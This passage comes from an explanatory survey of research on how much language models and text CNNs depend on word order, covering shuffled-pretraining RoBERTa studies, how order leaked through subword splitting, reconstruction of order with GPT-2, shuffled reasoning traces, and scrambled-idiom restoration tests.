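These models had all seen normal English in pretraining, so they might have learned something from its order that survived the shuffling of the test texts. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed that possibility, or tried to. They pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words of every sentence so that none kept its place. In another version they kept some runs of four words together, and in a third they left the text alone but took the position embeddings out of the model, which makes it blind to order. They then fine-tuned and tested each model on normal text. The table gives accuracies, and the MNLI column is for the genres seen in training:

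| Pretraining | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8% | 92.5% | 73.6% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled, runs of four words kept | 92.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| All words shuffled | 90.4% | 89.1% | 68.5% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 83.2% | 77.6% | 54.8% | 63.4% | 57.2% |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the model pretrained on fully shuffled text averaged 3.3 points lower than the one pretrained on normal text. PAWS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, where a swap may or may not have changed the meaning. The model without position embeddings did about as well on it as one with no pretraining (56.6%), but the shuffled model reached 89.7%, so it must have been using word order.

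The model could have learned to use word order during fine-tuning, which used normal sentences. To check, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences and tested on normal ones. Accuracy hardly changed on QQP and QNLI but fell noticeably on the other tasks, and word order in fine-tuning mattered most for PAWS, RTE and CoLA. They conclude that pretraining mostly teaches a model which words occur together, and that the model can learn whatever it needs about word order afterwards.

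The drop in performance was much larger without fine-tuning. When the models had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, with another noun between the subject and the verb, the normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Shuffled pretraining had considerably weakened the model's grammar, and GLUE was a poor test for detecting this.

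### How order leaked into the shuffled text

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a flaw in the shuffling itself. RoBERTa doesn't read whole words. A program first splits rarer words into pieces from a fixed list, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled before this split. Suppose the list breaks *unwatchable* into *un*, *watch* and *able*:

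1. The sentence is *the ending was unwatchable*.
2. Shuffling the words gives *ending unwatchable the was*.
3. Splitting gives *ending un watch able the was*. The three pieces are still side by side and in their original order.
4. Pretraining hides *watch*. The best clues are the pieces just before and just after it, and the model can only find those by using the position embeddings. Training therefore rewards it for learning which positions are neighbours.
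5. Every long word repeats the lesson. When fine-tuning on normal text begins, the model can already look at neighbouring words, which is most of what it needs for a phrase like *not good*.

Splitting first and shuffling the pieces would give something like *able ending was un the watch*, where the neighbours of *watch* reveal nothing.

Even in its first layer, the full-size shuffled model did tend to attend to adjacent pieces, a pattern Ravishankar and colleagues compare to a convolutional window. To isolate the cause, they trained small RoBERTa models on 100,000 sentences, shuffling the words before splitting them into pieces for some models and after for others. Position embeddings showed more structure when the shuffle came first.

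Some structure remained even with the pieces shuffled, and Ravishankar and colleagues trace it to sentence length. Short sentences use different words from long ones (*thank* is common in very short ones), so a word gives some information about where its sentence will end. They confirmed this by training models on words drawn at random according to their frequencies. A model learned something about positions when short and long sentences had separate word frequencies, but not when all sentences shared the same ones. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance when shuffled.

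None of this shows how much of the shuffled model's success came from the leak. Measuring that would require pretraining a full-size model on shuffled pieces and then fine-tuning it on GLUE, and the small models were not designed for such tasks.

Another of their tests is weak evidence that the models know English word order. They fed normal sentences to the full-size models and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the final vectors of two words, which came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for the one without position embeddings. But a model with position embeddings receives every word's place as input, so the result shows only that this information survives to the last layer.

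Their strongest evidence is from harder tasks. WinoGrande requires a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*. Both names fit equally well, so the answer depends on who explained what to whom. The normal model scored 62.9%, the shuffled one 55.7% and the one without positions 52.7%, with guessing at 50%. On ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, the F1 scores were 73.5, 61.1 and 23.8. Over six tasks of this kind, the shuffled model trailed the normal one by 8.1 points on average, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. The designers of WinoGrande and ReCoRD, two of the tasks with the largest gaps, had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

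The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues also thought that GLUE might be too easy a test, and both sets of results show that the networks represent word order and score high on tasks that barely require it.

### Working out the order from the words

Much of the order in an English sentence is redundant, which is another reason a model can lose it with little effect on performance. Whitammer and colleagues, whose method searches for the order of a text's words to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability, measured this redundancy by withholding the order of the seven words before the one GPT-2 had to predict. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders in 83% of cases. With each order weighted by its probability, GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% when given the true order. Weighting all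 orders equally gave 14.3%.

They then fine-tuned BERT on normal text and tested it on three versions of the GLUE sentences:

| Task | Normal order | Random order | Order chosen with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% |
| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

The reconstructed order recovered more than 70% of the performance lost to shuffling on every task except SST-2, where it recovered less than half. That is odd, since single words matter so much in SST-2. Either word order in review sentences carries more information than the other results suggest, or GPT-2 often reconstructed it wrongly, and we can't tell which from the scores. The method does make mistakes that reverse the meaning. In one Wikipedia sentence, an essay by Mao furthered the thesis of Marx and Lenin, but in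 the reconstruction, an essay by Marx and Lenin furthered Mao's thesis.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, attributed the whole pattern to redundancy. They estimated how much a scrambled sentence reveals about the original, and found that models kept their predictions more often when it revealed more, meaning that order added little. Results differed greatly between tasks. On SST-2, predictions almost always stayed the same whatever the estimate, but on RTE they were close to random for sentences in which order was informative.

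### Scrambled text in 2025 and 2026

In tests on larger and newer models, the effect of shuffling depends on the task even more sharply. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, let three language models reason in writing about problems from competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and competitive programming (CodeElo). They then shuffled all the words of that reasoning and made the model answer immediately from the shuffled text.

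| Model | Maths, intact reasoning | Maths, words shuffled | Maths, no reasoning | Code, intact reasoning | Code, words shuffled | Code, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 78.0% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 91.3% | 62.2% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 88.7% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 63.5% | 27.2% | 0.0% |

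Shuffling the reasoning didn't lower the scores of two of the three models on the maths problems. The reasoning usually states the answer, often several times, so the model mostly has to find a number. When the reasoning was left in its normal order but the correct answer was blanked out wherever it occurred, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Every model scored much lower on code, where lines and symbols must come in the right order. OLMo did worse with shuffled reasoning than with none. Chen and colleagues conclude that extracting an answer is largely independent of order above the level of words, but only their maths results support this, not their code results.

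Shuffling word pieces instead of words lowered the maths scores to 1.3%, 3.3% and 16.3%. A word shuffle keeps the pieces of each word in order, as it did in the pretraining text of the shuffled RoBERTa models, and this remaining order evidently raises the scores a great deal.

*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* tested multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning. The models had to fill in one hidden word in each of about 300 sentences per language. Scrambling the sentences cut accuracy by 91% to 98% in all five languages. In English, multilingual BERT fell from 21.9% to 1.6%, and the multilingual RoBERTa from 30.3% to 0.6%. Accuracy fell this sharply even in Russian, whose word endings show who does what to whom. On GLUE, by contrast, BERT and RoBERTa mostly gave the same labels after shuffling. A person might not do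 much better at filling in the hidden word, since nothing in a scrambled sentence shows what role it played, but there is no human baseline.

The most demanding test asks a model to restore the original order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, collected 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order, and gave twelve language models every possible scrambling. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of them, where guessing would get about 4%. People restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20.1% to 62.2%, but helped other models much less and made one worse. The models often explained an expression's meaning correctly and still got its order wrong, so a test that scored only meaning would have missed the failure.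 Kang and colleagues ran the models between October 2025 and January 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

Whole sentences give a model more context. According to *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 could undo 95% of the damage, measured in character edits, when the letters of every word in a sentence were scrambled. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) used much weaker models, GPT-2 networks pretrained only on disordered English. After fine-tuning on 100,000 pairs of shuffled and normal sentences, the models restored about 23% of short spoken sentences exactly. They restored almost none of the sentences from books, which averaged 47 words, though their output still read fluently. The words of a long sentence can be arranged in many plausible orders, and the models had no way to identify the original.

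*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different language models internally represent the same sentences. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 when it received the same words scrambled, which was no higher than for a list of words. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, and its effect developed in deeper layers.

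Some current tasks depend on word order as little as topic classification did. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers can tell which language model wrote a text almost as well after its words are shuffled, because the models differ so much in word choice. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 could still write passable one-sentence summaries of code after the code was completely shuffled, but adds that this doesn't show that the model works internally as a bag of words.

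### What follows for the CNN results

A high score on shuffled text also doesn't show that a text CNN can't represent word order. In Taware and colleagues' test, the CNN kept 93% of its correct predictions on SST-2 after shuffling. Fine-tuned transformers kept 84% on the same task, but the same kind of model fell to chance on CoLA, so the SST-2 result doesn't show that transformers can't represent order. High rates on SST-2 may instead reflect the task and what training rewarded.

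The transformers lost more predictions than the CNN, which may mean that they relied more on order. The comparison is rough because Pham and colleagues balanced the labels and dropped very short sentences. Even taken at face value, it only concerns what the trained networks used, not what a CNN could learn on a task like CoLA or PAWS.

A shuffling test shows that a model can represent word order only through the predictions that change. Shuffling never changes a width-1 CNN's predictions, but it changed about 7% of the correct predictions of Taware and colleagues' CNN on SST-2 and 14% on TREC. Unless the two versions of a text differed in something besides word order, those changes mean that the network represented some of that order.
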